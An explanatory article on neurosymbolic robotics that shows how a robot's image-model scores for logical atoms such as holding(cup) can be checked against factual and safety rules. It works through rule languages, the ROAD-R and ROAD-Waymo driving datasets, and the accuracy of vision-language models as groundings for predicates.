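# Checking a Robot's Visual Beliefs Against Logical Rules

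## What the parts are and how they fit together

Many robots split the work of understanding a scene between two kinds of software. Neural networks turn camera images into scores, such as 0.7 that a cup is standing on a table. A logical program then works with statements such as "the cup is on the table" and rules about which statements can be true together. The field that combines the two is called neurosymbolic AI. It appeals to roboticists because the rules expose some of the networks' mistakes, and because a person can read what the robot takes to be true before it moves. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbols have well-defined meanings and take a direct part in learning or inference. A network that merely prints a written explanation next to its output does not qualify under this definition.

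Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a cup from the table to the sink. From one camera frame, its image model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the gripper is holding the cup" and 0.7 to "the cup is on the table". Under the robot's rules, these statements can't both be true, because a cup in the gripper is no longer on the table. Their probabilities should therefore add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.3. So at least one of them is too high, unless the rule is wrong.

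The example is invented, but the error is realistic. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) tested a vision-language model (VLM), a model that answers text questions about images, on pictures of a real Franka robot arm working with a mug, a plate and a sponge. The model judged four of six properties correctly every time. It judged "holding" and "gripper empty" correctly only 60% of the time, and those two properties caused all the planning failures in that experiment. (An image counted as correct for "holding" only if the answer was right for every object.) Only the sponge caused errors, perhaps because its colour was close to the background. The same model made no mistakes when the camera was closer to the objects. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a similar confusion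 in a simulated household, where a radio stood behind the gripper and the VLM answered that the robot was already holding the book it had to shelve.

### The vocabulary

An *image model* is any learned component that turns camera images into scores for objects, attributes or relations, such as a VLM or a detector that draws boxes around cups.

A *predicate* is a named property or relation that can be true or false of objects, such as holding(x) or on(x, y). Replacing the variables with particular objects gives an *atom*, such as on(cup, table). Only atoms, not predicates, can be true or false of a scene. Planning researchers often call atoms "fluents" or "grounded predicates".

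*Grounding* links an atom to sensor data by estimating how likely the atom is to be true. The word has other uses, which cause some confusion. In *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning from images, a predicate is "grounded" as soon as someone fills its slots, before any camera is involved. Mättas and colleagues point out that builders of language-model software use "grounding" to mean retrieving or citing documents, which does not guarantee that a symbol matches the world.

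A grounding can be a simple geometric rule. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts from geometry, so on(x, y) holds if the centre of x lies above the supporting surface of y, within a set distance. Other systems learn the grounding. *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) describes a method that gives each concept a short program and a learned vector, and scores "left of" by comparing its vector with one that represents a pair of objects. The score measures similarity, so a score of 0.7 need not mean that the relation holds 70% of the time. Scores have good *calibration* when they do match how often the relation holds.

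The *knowledge base* is the store of concepts, facts and rules that the robot reasons with. Its *ontology* defines what kinds of things there are and how they relate, for example that a knife is a kitchen utensil and that its main function is cutting food. In *Combining Perception and Knowledge Processing for Everyday Manipulation*, Pangercic, Tenorth and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that was queried for objects on the table that can cut food and returned knife1. The image model only had to recognise a knife, because the ontology supplied the fact that knives cut food.

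The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to atoms, or to whole states of the scene. A state specifies whether each atom is true or false. The two atoms about the cup give four possible states: the cup is only in the gripper, only on the table, in both places, or in neither. The rule excludes "both" but allows "neither", because the cup could be in a cupboard.

Rules come in two sorts. A *factual rule* describes what can be true, so a breach points to a perceptual error or a mistake in the rule. A *safety rule* describes what ought to be true, for example that no knife should lie at the edge of the table. If the image model gives a probability of 0.9 to a knife at the edge, there is most likely a knife there. Azran and colleagues give zero probability to every state that breaks their constraints and rescale the rest. This is reasonable because their constraints are factual,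 and a planning program derives them from the definitions of the robot's actions. Applied to the knife rule, the same step would delete a correct report of a hazard. The system has to apply safety rules later, when it chooses the robot's actions or decides whether to raise an alarm. For example, the "shields" in the survey by Mättas and colleagues are filters that block disallowed actions while a system runs.

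### One camera frame, from image to log

The robot first has to find the objects. Oloo and colleagues use a camera that records colour and depth, merge its views into a three-dimensional map, and divide the map into separate objects. Each object gets an identifier, a position, a bounding box and a numerical summary of its appearance that the system can match to words. In the kitchen, this step yields a table and a cup. The cup also needs an *anchor*, a record that ties the symbol cup-1 to the same cup from frame to frame.

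The system of Azran and colleagues then scores each atom. It queries a VLM with one question per atom and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "true", "false" and "null" (too little evidence) as its next word. Unless "null" is the most likely, the score is the probability of "true" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "true" and "false". For example, if the VLM assigns 0.54 to "true", 0.36 to "false" and 0.10 to "null" for holding(cup), the score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6.

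Next, the rule check finds that holding(cup) at 0.6 and on(cup, table) at 0.7 exceed what their rule allows, and it flags the frame with the names of both atoms and the rule. The system then forms its belief by spreading probability over the four states, removing the forbidden one, and rescaling the probabilities of the other three to sum to 1. It also merges the result with the evidence from earlier frames.

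Azran and colleagues collect the most likely states until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then look for one plan that works from all of them. Planning from only the most likely state is simpler, but if that state wrongly puts the cup in the gripper, the robot travels to the sink with nothing. For the misread book, the resulting plan has the robot try to place the book on the shelf at once, then go to the book, grasp it and place it. The later steps are unnecessary if the robot was already holding the book, but the plan works either way.

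The system updates its atoms when the robot acts. When the robot built by Oloo and colleagues executes pick(cup, table), the system deletes on(cup, table), adds holding(robot, cup), and takes a new image to check that the grasp worked. If the grasp failed, the system corrects its record to match the image and plans again. In 100 trials on a real mobile robot, this loop completed 88% of tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. These figures measure the whole loop, including the robot's movements to get a better view, so they are weak evidence of how much the readable atoms help.

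The last step is the log, which should hold what someone would need to investigate later: the image, the raw scores, the flagged rule, the belief, the plan and each belief's *provenance*, meaning the sensor, model or database it came from. Pangercic and colleagues built part of this. Their robot stores each cluster of depth points it finds with an identifier, the region and the time, and classifies the object only when a query requires it. The raw scores are the easiest item to leave out, but losing them would probably do the most harm. The rescaling step makes the belief obey the rule, so an investigator can't tell from the belief alone that the image model's scores ever broke one.

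### Inconsistent and weakly supported observations

An observation is *inconsistent* when it contains strong scores that cannot all be right. It is *weakly supported* when no score is strong enough to act on. Scores of 0.6 for holding(cup) and 0.7 for on(cup, table) are inconsistent because a system that accepts anything above 0.5 would record both atoms as true. If the scores were 0.30 and 0.35, the conflict would disappear, since the cup could be somewhere else, but the scores would be too weak to establish where it is. Whether a score counts as strong depends partly on the threshold the designer chooses. For a robot that acts only on scores above 0.8, the original pair would be too weak to use as well as contradictory.

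The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inconsistency means that something is wrong, but not necessarily the image model. Two cups, one in the gripper and one on the table, may share a single name. Or the rule may be too crude. In the action definitions that Azran and colleagues use, an object stops being on top of anything once it is grasped, so the two atoms can never be true together. But a real gripper closes on the cup before lifting it off the table, and an image model that scored both atoms high between those two moments would be right.

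Weak support means that evidence is missing, so the robot needs more. Oloo and colleagues ask a VLM the same question in several wordings, such as whether the cup is on the table and whether it is resting on the table surface. If the answers disagree, the robot moves and looks again. If they agree, the system still checks whether the view was good enough to tell, because a model can give the same unfounded answer every time.

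Azran and colleagues offer the "null" answer for a related reason. The training data of VLMs mostly pairs questions with images that contain the answer, so a model's score for an object out of view is not very reliable. When "null" is the most likely answer, the system records 0.5, which leaves the belief unchanged. This works for the arithmetic, but a person reading the log can't tell from a 0.5 alone whether the cup was out of sight or was in clear view and the model's answer was uncertain.

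Merler and colleagues use "inconsistent" in a slightly different sense, to mean that the VLM's answers don't match what the robot's last or next action requires. When this happens, their system queries the VLM about every atom again. Because the system takes yes-or-no answers, the planner treats a barely favoured "yes" the same as a near-certain one.

### What an end-to-end model does instead

An *end-to-end model* learns to map camera images and an instruction to robot actions, with no required symbolic step. The main current kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA). In the kitchen robot, a VLA would take the image and the words "put the cup in the sink" and output commands for the arm. The network may well represent internally whether the gripper holds the cup, since the task would be hard otherwise. But the design doesn't link that representation to the name holding(cup), so there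 is no score to compare with a rule. If the robot moves an empty gripper to the sink, an engineer has to infer the misperception from the movement.

In some systems that fall in between, a VLM writes a plan in readable steps but doesn't describe the scene. Azran and colleagues tested one on a bowl inside a closed cabinet. Its plan was to go to the bowl, grasp it and carry it to the sink. A reader can infer that the model treated the bowl as reachable, though the system didn't record that assumption.

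### Where the approach comes from

Shakey, a robot at SRI International, was one of the first systems to represent what it perceived as statements in logic and to plan from them. According to Pangercic and colleagues, the field then split into researchers who worked on recognising objects and researchers who worked on planning. The planning researchers mostly assumed that a correct logical description of the scene was already available.

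*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes the general difficulty with that assumption. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone would find that every definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they are about. A program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and whatever meaning its symbols have comes from the people who read them. Harnad proposed grounding symbols from the bottom up. Learned or innate detectors pick out the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything else a horse might be confused with. The names of those categories become the elementary symbols, and further symbols get their meaning from combinations of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

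An image model connected to a predicate is a detector of this sort. But Harnad wanted more than a reliable connection. He wanted meaning to be intrinsic to the system, and philosophers still disagree about what that would take. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) compares rival formulations of the problem and adds its own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed the challenge only at symbolic AI and thought it solvable. A robot builder only needs to ask the narrower question of whether on(cup, table) scores high when the cup is on the table and low when it is not.

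Roboticists have studied one part of the problem under the name *anchoring*. Coradeschi and Saffiotti first defined it in 2000, in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, as the process of creating and maintaining the link between symbols and sensor data that refer to the same physical object. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, limit anchoring to individual things such as "cup-22" and leave general properties such as "blue" to symbol grounding in general.

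Large robot knowledge bases followed, including KnowRob, which Tenorth and Beetz presented in 2009. KnowRob stores a robot's knowledge as classes of objects and instances of them. K-CoPMan, the system that Pangercic and colleagues describe, extended KnowRob with predicates that call perception routines on demand, so a programmer could query the scene like a database. Its main demonstration was inferring what was missing from a half-laid table. For one lunch scene, it estimated a probability of 1.00 that the diner would need a glass, 0.85 for a bowl and 0.51 for a cup. It then kept every object whose probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the glass and the cup both counted as "needed", and the difference between their probabilities was lost.

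VLMs have since made new predicates much easier to add. Before them, according to Merler and colleagues, connecting a classical planner to a camera required a model trained for the particular domain. Now a template turns holding(bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and a general-purpose model answers. One early system queried the VLM about every possible combination of predicate and objects, which does not scale, since twenty objects produce 380 questions for on(x, y) alone. Most such systems also passed the VLM's answers to the planner as settled facts. Keeping the probabilities, as Azran and colleagues do, is a recent step, and they have so far tested it only in simulation.

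## Choosing the concepts and writing the rules

VLMs have made predicates easy to add, but deciding which ones to keep is harder. A good predicate describes something the robot's sensors can detect, and at least one rule or action uses it. A kitchen robot needs to know whether a cup is clean inside, but a side-on camera can't see the inside. The camera can easily detect that the cup is blue, but if no rule mentions colour, the rules can't expose a wrong score.

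*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) is a well-documented example from driving research. It provides 243 logical rules for a collection of labelled road videos. The rules use 41 labels for road users, actions and locations, and each label appears in 2 to 31 rules. One label, "wait to cross", names an intention, which a camera cannot see, so its definition relies on visible signs: the person stands still on a pavement, facing the road. Anyone can check for these signs, but they also fit a person who is looking out for a taxi.

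If two people can't agree on a label for the same footage, an image model trained on their answers probably won't resolve the disagreement. Khan, Teeti and colleagues had annotators label some sequences twice to find such ambiguities when building *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a larger set of American driving videos.

Predicates can also be too fine or too coarse. Sridharan's *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* describes a robot that keeps two linked descriptions of its surroundings, one coarse and one fine. The robot plans by logic in the coarse description, then carries out each step by reasoning with probabilities over the relevant part of the fine one. In the kitchen, on(cup, table) would belong to the coarse description, and the cup's exact position on the table would belong to the fine one.

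### Kinds of rule

A *class hierarchy* places one kind of thing inside another, such as mugs inside cups. Every mug is a cup, so the score for "mug" should never exceed the score for "cup". An image model that scores the two separately can easily break this rule, for example by giving "mug" 0.8 and "cup" 0.5.

*Disjoint classes*, such as cup and knife, have no members in common. *Mutual exclusion* applies the same idea to conditions that change, such as holding(cup) and on(cup, table). In both cases, the probabilities of the two classes or conditions should add up to at most 1. An object's class is permanent, so if the robot records cup-1 as a cup in one frame and a knife in the next, the frames conflict. But a cup can be on the table in one frame and in the gripper a few seconds later without any conflict.

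A *spatial rule* constrains positions. For example, if the book is on the box, the box is not on the book. A *temporal rule* connects one moment with the next. For example, a cup on the table stays there unless something moves it. Temporal rules catch errors that look fine in any single frame. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows an image model that labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. A mutual exclusion rule, which says a light cannot be both red and green, catches that error. If the model had labelled the light only green in the second frame, catching the error would have required a temporal rule about how lights change. ROAD-R has no temporal rules, since each of its 243 rules applies to one object in one frame.

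### How a rule depends on its definitions

The rule that a cup can't be both in the gripper and on the table depends on what "holding" means. If holding(x) means only that the fingers have closed around x, the rule is false, because the gripper closes on a cup before lifting it. If it means the gripper has lifted x clear of every surface, the rule is true by definition.

The second meaning makes the rule more reliable but the scores less so, because a gap of a few millimetres under a cup is harder to see than closed fingers. The designer also has to reword the question, since a VLM asked "Is the robot holding the cup?" could reasonably answer yes as soon as the fingers close. One solution is to use two predicates, grasped(x) for closed fingers and lifted(x) for clearance, and write the exclusion only for lifted(x) and on(x, table).

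A stranger rule in ROAD-R is that a cyclist cannot brake. Real cyclists can, but the rule makes sense for the labels because the definition of "brake" includes lit brake lights. Another rule lists cyclists among the road users that can brake. The two rules are logically consistent, because the second doesn't require any cyclist to brake, but someone who read only one of them would misunderstand what the system allows.

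### Keeping factual and safety rules apart

Giunchiglia and colleagues deliberately left out the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, because real pedestrians break it. Suppose someone had included it as a factual rule: a pedestrian who is crossing the road is at a marked crossing. One of the methods tested on ROAD-R changes an image model's labels until they obey every rule. If the model correctly labelled a person crossing elsewhere, this method would have to change at least one correct label. It might remove "crossing", or add a marked crossing that isn't there. Either way, the car would lose the information it most needs. Cars do encounter people crossing elsewhere. *Machine Learning with Requirements* recalls a crash in March 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a designated crossing.

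Software can't tell from a rule's logical form whether the rule is factual. "No knife is at the edge of the table" and "no knife is inside the solid tabletop" have the same form, so whoever writes a rule has to label it as factual or not. A reasonable test is whether a genuine photograph could ever show the rule broken. A photograph can show a knife at the edge of a table, so the first rule can't be factual.

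### Rule languages

Rule languages differ most in how they treat a fact that nobody has recorded. The *open-world assumption* treats a missing fact as unknown, while the *closed-world assumption* treats it as false. This matters for a robot because its camera captures only part of the room. If a cereal box hides a cup, the cup goes unrecorded, and a closed-world program concludes that the space behind the box is free. A common compromise is to assume a closed world only for the areas the robot has looked at.

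| Language | How it treats a missing fact | What it can check | Main limit for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL (Web Ontology Language) | Unknown | Whether facts and class definitions contradict each other | No probabilities, and no built-in account of change |
| SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) | A breach, if a rule requires the fact | Whether the records are complete and well formed | Reports a breach without working out what is true instead |
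| Answer set programming | False by default, though authors can also state that a fact is known to be false | Which complete descriptions of a scene obey all the rules, including rules with exceptions | The number of rule instances grows quickly with the number of objects |
| PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) | False | Whether an action is possible, and whether a plan reaches its goal | Takes the description of the current state as correct |
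| Probabilistic logic programs, such as ProbLog | False, with probability 0 | How probable an atom is, given the scores and rules | Exact calculation can take exponentially longer as scenes grow |

A rule that every cup rests on exactly one thing shows how OWL and SHACL differ. If the record for cup-1 lists no support, a SHACL checker reports a violation. An OWL program reports no error and infers that cup-1 rests on some unnamed thing. If the record lists both the table and the shelf, SHACL again reports a violation, while OWL infers that "table" and "shelf" are two names for the same thing, unless someone has declared them different. OWL is therefore a good choice for the ontology but a poor one for finding gaps in the robot's observations.

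Answer set programming handles the temporal rule about the cup well. An author can write that the cup is still on the table unless the program can derive that something moved it, and the program withdraws that conclusion when new facts imply a move. Of the five, only probabilistic logic programs, in their standard form, accept a score of 0.6 for holding(cup) directly. With the others, the designer usually has to turn scores into plain facts first.

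### Deriving mutual exclusions from a planning model

A designer who has already written a PDDL model doesn't need to write every exclusion by hand. The model lists what each action requires and what it changes. The kitchen robot might have two actions:

- pick(x, s) requires on(x, s) and an empty gripper. It makes holding(x) true, and makes on(x, s) and "gripper empty" false.
- place(x, s) requires holding(x). It makes on(x, s) and "gripper empty" true, and makes holding(x) false.

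A program can propose that at most one of holding(cup), on(cup, table) and on(cup, sink) is ever true, and then prove it by induction. At the start the cup is only on the table, so one of the three is true. Picking up the cup adds holding(cup) but removes the "on" atom it required. Placing the cup adds one "on" atom and removes holding(cup). Neither action raises the count, so it never exceeds one, and every pair in the group is mutually exclusive. The program can prove in the same way that the gripper never holds two objects at once. Some planners, including Fast Downward, search for such groups because the groups make planning more efficient.

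The proof covers only situations that the model's own actions can produce. If a person can stack one cup inside another but the robot has no such action, the program may derive an exclusion that doesn't hold in the real kitchen. The derived rules also depend on the model's simplifications. In this model, picking up a cup takes no time, so holding(cup) has to mean "lifted clear" even if nobody wrote that down. The method also helps find mistakes in the model. If the model omits the fact that pick(x, s) makes on(x, s) false, the proof fails and an expected exclusion is missing from the list.

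### Hard and weighted rules

A *hard rule* allows no exceptions, while a *weighted rule* adds a penalty when it is broken. The program looks for the description of the scene with the lowest total penalty. The rule that an object can't be in two places at once should be hard. The rule that cups usually stand upright should be weighted, because a hard version would stop the robot from ever recognising an overturned cup. Even a weighted rule biases the robot's beliefs towards what is normal, which is useful when the image is blurred but harmful when something unusual has really happened.

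Weights can also go on the observations. The method that corrects ROAD-R labels keeps all the rules hard and gives each label a penalty for changing it. A solver then finds the changes that satisfy every rule with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the image model scores a traffic light 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, and the rules forbid having both. If every change has the same penalty, dropping red is as good as dropping green. One version sets the penalty by multiplying each score by a measure of how well the model detects that label in general. If that measure is 0.5 for red and 0.4 for green (invented figures), the penalties are 0.45 for red and 0.24 for green, so the solver drops green.

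Giunchiglia and colleagues found that penalizing all changes equally made all six of the image models they tested less accurate, whereas penalties based on reliability never did. Finding the correction with the lowest total penalty is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but their solver took about a thousandth of a second.

### ROAD-R in detail

ROAD-R adds 243 rules to an earlier dataset of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, filmed from a car in Oxford. Of these rules, 214 are mutual exclusions; for example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Another 27 specify what a label requires; for example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Of the last two, one requires every box to contain a road user or traffic light, and the other requires everything except traffic lights to have a location. Together the rules permit about 5 million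 of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only rules that every label in the dataset satisfied. The last step made the rules consistent with the data, but it doesn't prove that the rules are true. It also removed a true rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect training labels violated it. *Machine Learning with Requirements* mentions another error of this kind, in which vehicles were labelled as both incoming and outgoing.

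The check also accepted the rule that a traffic light can't be red and amber at once. This is false in Britain, where lights show both colours together just before they turn green. The dataset defines each colour label only by whether that light is lit, so both labels should apply then. The rule passed because the annotators evidently never recorded both together.

The six image models (C2D, I3D, RCN, RCLSTM, RCGRU and SlowFast) process video in different ways, but all ran inside the same object detector. Trained without the rules, they broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions when any score above 0.1 counted as a label. With a threshold of 0.9, the share rose to 99%. *Machine Learning with Requirements* gives the lowest share as 89%. All six sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green. RCGRU broke rules more often than C2D, even though it was more accurate.

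These percentages are probably less bad than they sound. At a threshold of 1, no score counts, so every box has no labels and breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require a road user and a location. The models also broke about two rules per prediction on average, so many of the breaches, at least at high thresholds, were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A robot should respond differently to a missing label than to a contradiction, so a single figure for "predictions that break a rule" is of limited use without a breakdown by rule.

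The researchers then added a penalty for broken rules to the training. They tried three formulas from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree. For two mutually exclusive labels with scores a and b, the penalties are:

- Łukasiewicz: a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative
- product: a × b
- Gödel: the smaller of a and b

For the cup, with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, the penalties are 0.3, 0.42 and 0.6. The first is the Łukasiewicz penalty, which is the amount by which the sum of the two scores exceeds 1. It is zero for scores of 0.30 and 0.35, while the other two formulas still penalise that pair although nothing is wrong with it.

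The table compares each model without rules to its best version with rules. The scores are frame mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Model | Without rules | Best version with rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 28.16 | 0.59 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.21 | 1.09 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.81 | 1.03 |
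| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.65 | 1.16 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 1.38 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.98 | 0.19 |

The gains are small, and each is the best of nine versions, so some of the improvement may come from selecting the best result. Nearly all of the improvement came from training, not from correcting the labels afterwards. For RCGRU, the penalty alone raised accuracy to 31.78, and the correction added only 0.03. But the penalty did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke rules. Only the correction step did, because it is designed to remove every violation.

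### What later work on ROAD-R achieved

Rules helped most when labels were scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, retrained the RCGRU model with different shares of the labelled data. The best penalty raised accuracy from 26.81 to 30.76 with 20% of the labels, and from 33.39 to 34.42 with all the labels. With all the labels, the other two penalties did slightly worse than the model without rules. Much of their work was on reducing memory use. They estimate that the usual way to compute the penalty needs more than 100 GiB for realistic numbers of rules and boxes, while their version ran on less than 25 GiB. *ROAD-R 2023* (2023), a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, set two open challenges: learning from few labels with the help of rules, and guaranteeing that predictions obey the rules.

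*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) reports that the output of another detector, DETR, satisfied every rule in 27.5% of frames. After a program called NeuPSL enforced the rules, the figure was 100%, and the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, went from 0.457 to 0.461. The F1 difference comes from a single run, so it is best read as no change. A frame usually contains several boxes, so frames with no breaches should be rarer than boxes with none, yet DETR's compliance rate per frame was higher than the six earlier models' rates per box. This may be because the detectors discard doubtful boxes differently.

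Other researchers have built the guarantee into the network itself. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, presents a method that makes any neural network obey a given set of rules by design, and *PiShield* (2024) is a software framework for adding such rules to networks. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) reports that CCN+ becomes too slow on large problems, partly because it turns each variable with many possible values into many yes-or-no variables. CASPER's method handles the variables one at a time. For each, it works out which values the rules still allow and adjusts the scores just enough for an allowed value to score highest. If a network gives yellow 0.3, red 0.5 and blue 0.2, and the rules require yellow, the adjusted scores are about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, with yellow slightly ahead of red.

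Konathala and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, Sudoku and route-finding puzzles, not on ROAD-R. On the largest route-finding maps, every path it produced was valid, compared with less than 7% for approximate methods. In Sudoku, 66% of the completed boards were correct. The other third obeyed the rules of Sudoku but were still wrong, just as a robot's scene description can satisfy every rule in the knowledge base without matching the room.

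ROAD-Waymo may offer the most practical lesson, because it reversed the order of work. Khan and colleagues wrote 251 rules before anyone labelled the videos, then checked the labels against the rules and sent every violation back to the annotators. After four rounds no violations were left, and the annotators had corrected labels for 6,276 of the dataset's roughly 54,000 tracked objects. The rules included the one about moving towards and away that ROAD-R had to drop. A robotics team that collects its own training images could do the same, and the corrected labels would justify the work of writing the rules even before the robot used them.

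### Rules drafted by language models

Writing a few hundred rules takes far less work than labelling hours of video, but it still takes an expert's time. A language model could draft the rules instead. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* also reports an experiment with 300 text puzzles about the order of objects. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 91% when it translated the clues into rules and NeuPSL solved them. GPT-4 sometimes wrote inaccurate rules, and the solver applied them as strictly as the accurate ones.

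Newer models would probably write better rules. But the puzzles state every rule in their text, whereas a model drafting rules for a kitchen has to supply them from general knowledge. It might write that cups rest only on tables, on shelves or in sinks, and leave out saucers. If that were a hard rule, the robot would reject every correct observation of a cup on a saucer.

A logic solver can check draft rules before any images are involved. It can confirm that at least one scene satisfies all the rules, and that each predicate is true in at least one such scene. If holding(x) is false in every scene the rules permit, the draft contains a mistake even though the rules don't contradict each other.

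The next step is to run each rule on scenes that people have labelled and count how often it applied and how often the labels violated it. Someone then has to look at the violations. If a label is wrong, it should go back to the annotators, as in ROAD-Waymo. If the scene is a real exception, the rule needs a narrower wording or a weight. Deleting every rule that a label violates is quicker, but ROAD-R lost a true rule that way.

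A rule that was never broken may have had few chances to fail. If it applied in n independent scenes and held in all of them, its true exception rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 scenes, that means below about 1%, which could still be many exceptions for a robot that checks the rule thousands of times a day. Neighbouring video frames are hardly independent, so 300 frames of the same cup provide little more evidence than one. The people labelling the scenes should also have the rule's definitions in front of them and be able to mark two conditions as true at once. Otherwise a false rule can pass the test, as happened with the red and amber lights.

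## Connecting image models to the predicates

Each predicate in the rules needs a grounding. There are four main ways to build one: calculating it from geometry, training a classifier on labelled atoms, querying a VLM, or training a network through the rules with labels only for the rules' conclusions. One robot can use different methods for different predicates.

| Method | What people have to label | Typical failure |
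|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Nothing, or a few examples for setting thresholds | The formula is cruder than the concept |
| Trained classifier | The truth of each atom in many images | Rare situations have too few labels |
| VLM | Only the images used for testing | Errors on small, distant or shadowed objects, often in several atoms at once |
| Training through the rules | Conclusions, such as "unsafe" | The conclusion is right but the atoms behind it are wrong |

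### Geometry

A geometric grounding is a formula over positions and sizes, like the test for on(x, y) that Oloo and colleagues start from. It needs no training, and anyone who can read the formula can work out why it gave a particular answer.

A simple formula often doesn't match the concept. Suppose a cup stands on the floor in front of a table. In the image, the cup's bounding box may lie entirely inside the table's box, so a formula that only measures overlap could wrongly classify the cup as being on the table. A depth camera would fix this case. But a formula that uses only boxes can't determine whether a knife points at a person, because a bounding box doesn't record which way an object points.

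*Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) compares two ways to decide whether one object in a photograph is part of another, such as a cap that is part of a bottle. The first is a formula that multiplies the share of one object's box that lies inside the other's by the detector's scores for the two object types, and answers yes if the result reaches 0.7. The second is a learned grounding, a network trained on labelled examples and logical rules. For indoor objects, the formula scored 0.172 and the network scored 0.598 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

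Geometry may not be the only cause of the low score. If the detector gave "bottle" and "cap" 0.8 each, their product was 0.64, and the formula returned "no" even when the cap lay completely inside the bottle's box.

### Classifiers trained on labelled atoms

The image models tested on ROAD-R are classifiers of this kind. People mark which labels are true in each of many images, and training adjusts the network until its scores match the marks as closely as possible. Each new predicate needs new marks, so the work of marking images grows with the vocabulary.

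Most atoms are also false most of the time. Twenty objects give 380 possible on(x, y) atoms, and only 20 of these are true if each object rests on one other. A classifier that always answered "false" would be right 95% of the time but useless to the robot.

The usual remedy is to give rare cases more weight in training, but this can hurt performance on common ones. *Faster-LTN* (Manigrasso, Miro and colleagues, 2021) tried it on an object detector with 20 classes. The weights raised average precision for boats from 59.7 to 70.3 but cut it for people, a very common class, from 72.6 to 49.5. The mean over all classes fell only slightly, from 73.8 to 72.1. This would be a bad trade for a robot that works near people, and anyone who checked only the mean would miss it.

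### Asking a vision-language model

With a VLM, adding a predicate only requires writing a new question. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false", as in the method of Azran and colleagues. If a provider returns only the text of the answer, the robot gets "true" or "false" without a score.

People still have to label some test images, because a model with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on some predicates. In the Franka experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 86.7% over the six predicates but scored only 60% each on "holding" and "gripper empty". It got these two wrong on nearly the same images, so about 60% of the images had a completely correct description.

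Errors that occur together are also hard for rules to catch. When GPT-5 missed the sponge in the gripper, it tended to get both predicates wrong, answering that the robot was not holding the sponge and that the gripper was empty. Those two answers are consistent, so they don't violate a rule that connects them.

A second robot, with two arms, opened a jar of peanut butter and spread it on bread. GPT-5 averaged 98.5% accuracy over twelve predicates for this task. Its lowest score was 88.3%, on "coated", which means that the knife has peanut butter on it. It scored 100% on eight of the others and slightly less on the remaining three. It got all twelve right on between 82% and 88% of the images, depending on how the errors overlapped.

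One wrong atom can break a plan, because a classical planner treats its starting state as true. If that state wrongly lists the knife as coated, the planner leaves out the scooping step and the robot spreads nothing. If it wrongly lists the gripper as empty, the plan may begin with picking up the mug while the robot is still holding the sponge. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the planning failures on the two-armed robot to the predicate "coated".

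They also varied the conditions, with only a few images for each:

- With the Franka camera farther from the objects, accuracy was 80% for "holding" and "gripper empty", and 90% for "mug full".
- In heavy shadow, accuracy on the two-armed robot fell to 80% for both predicates about the right gripper, and to 73.3% for whether the knife was in its container.
- With unfamiliar objects, accuracy for "stacked on" fell to 73.3% on the Franka arm. One possible cause is that the model took a small plate for a saucer.

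*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) avoids asking a VLM about every atom. The VLM first lists the objects in the image, then fills in a structured form with the atoms that hold. The form allows only known predicates and listed objects of the right type, so the VLM can't output a relation that isn't defined or use two names for the same block.

The table gives F1 scores for the atoms in two of the test settings, and for the objects in the kitchen.

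| Model | Atoms, photographs of real blocks | Atoms, simulated kitchen | Objects, simulated kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Small | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

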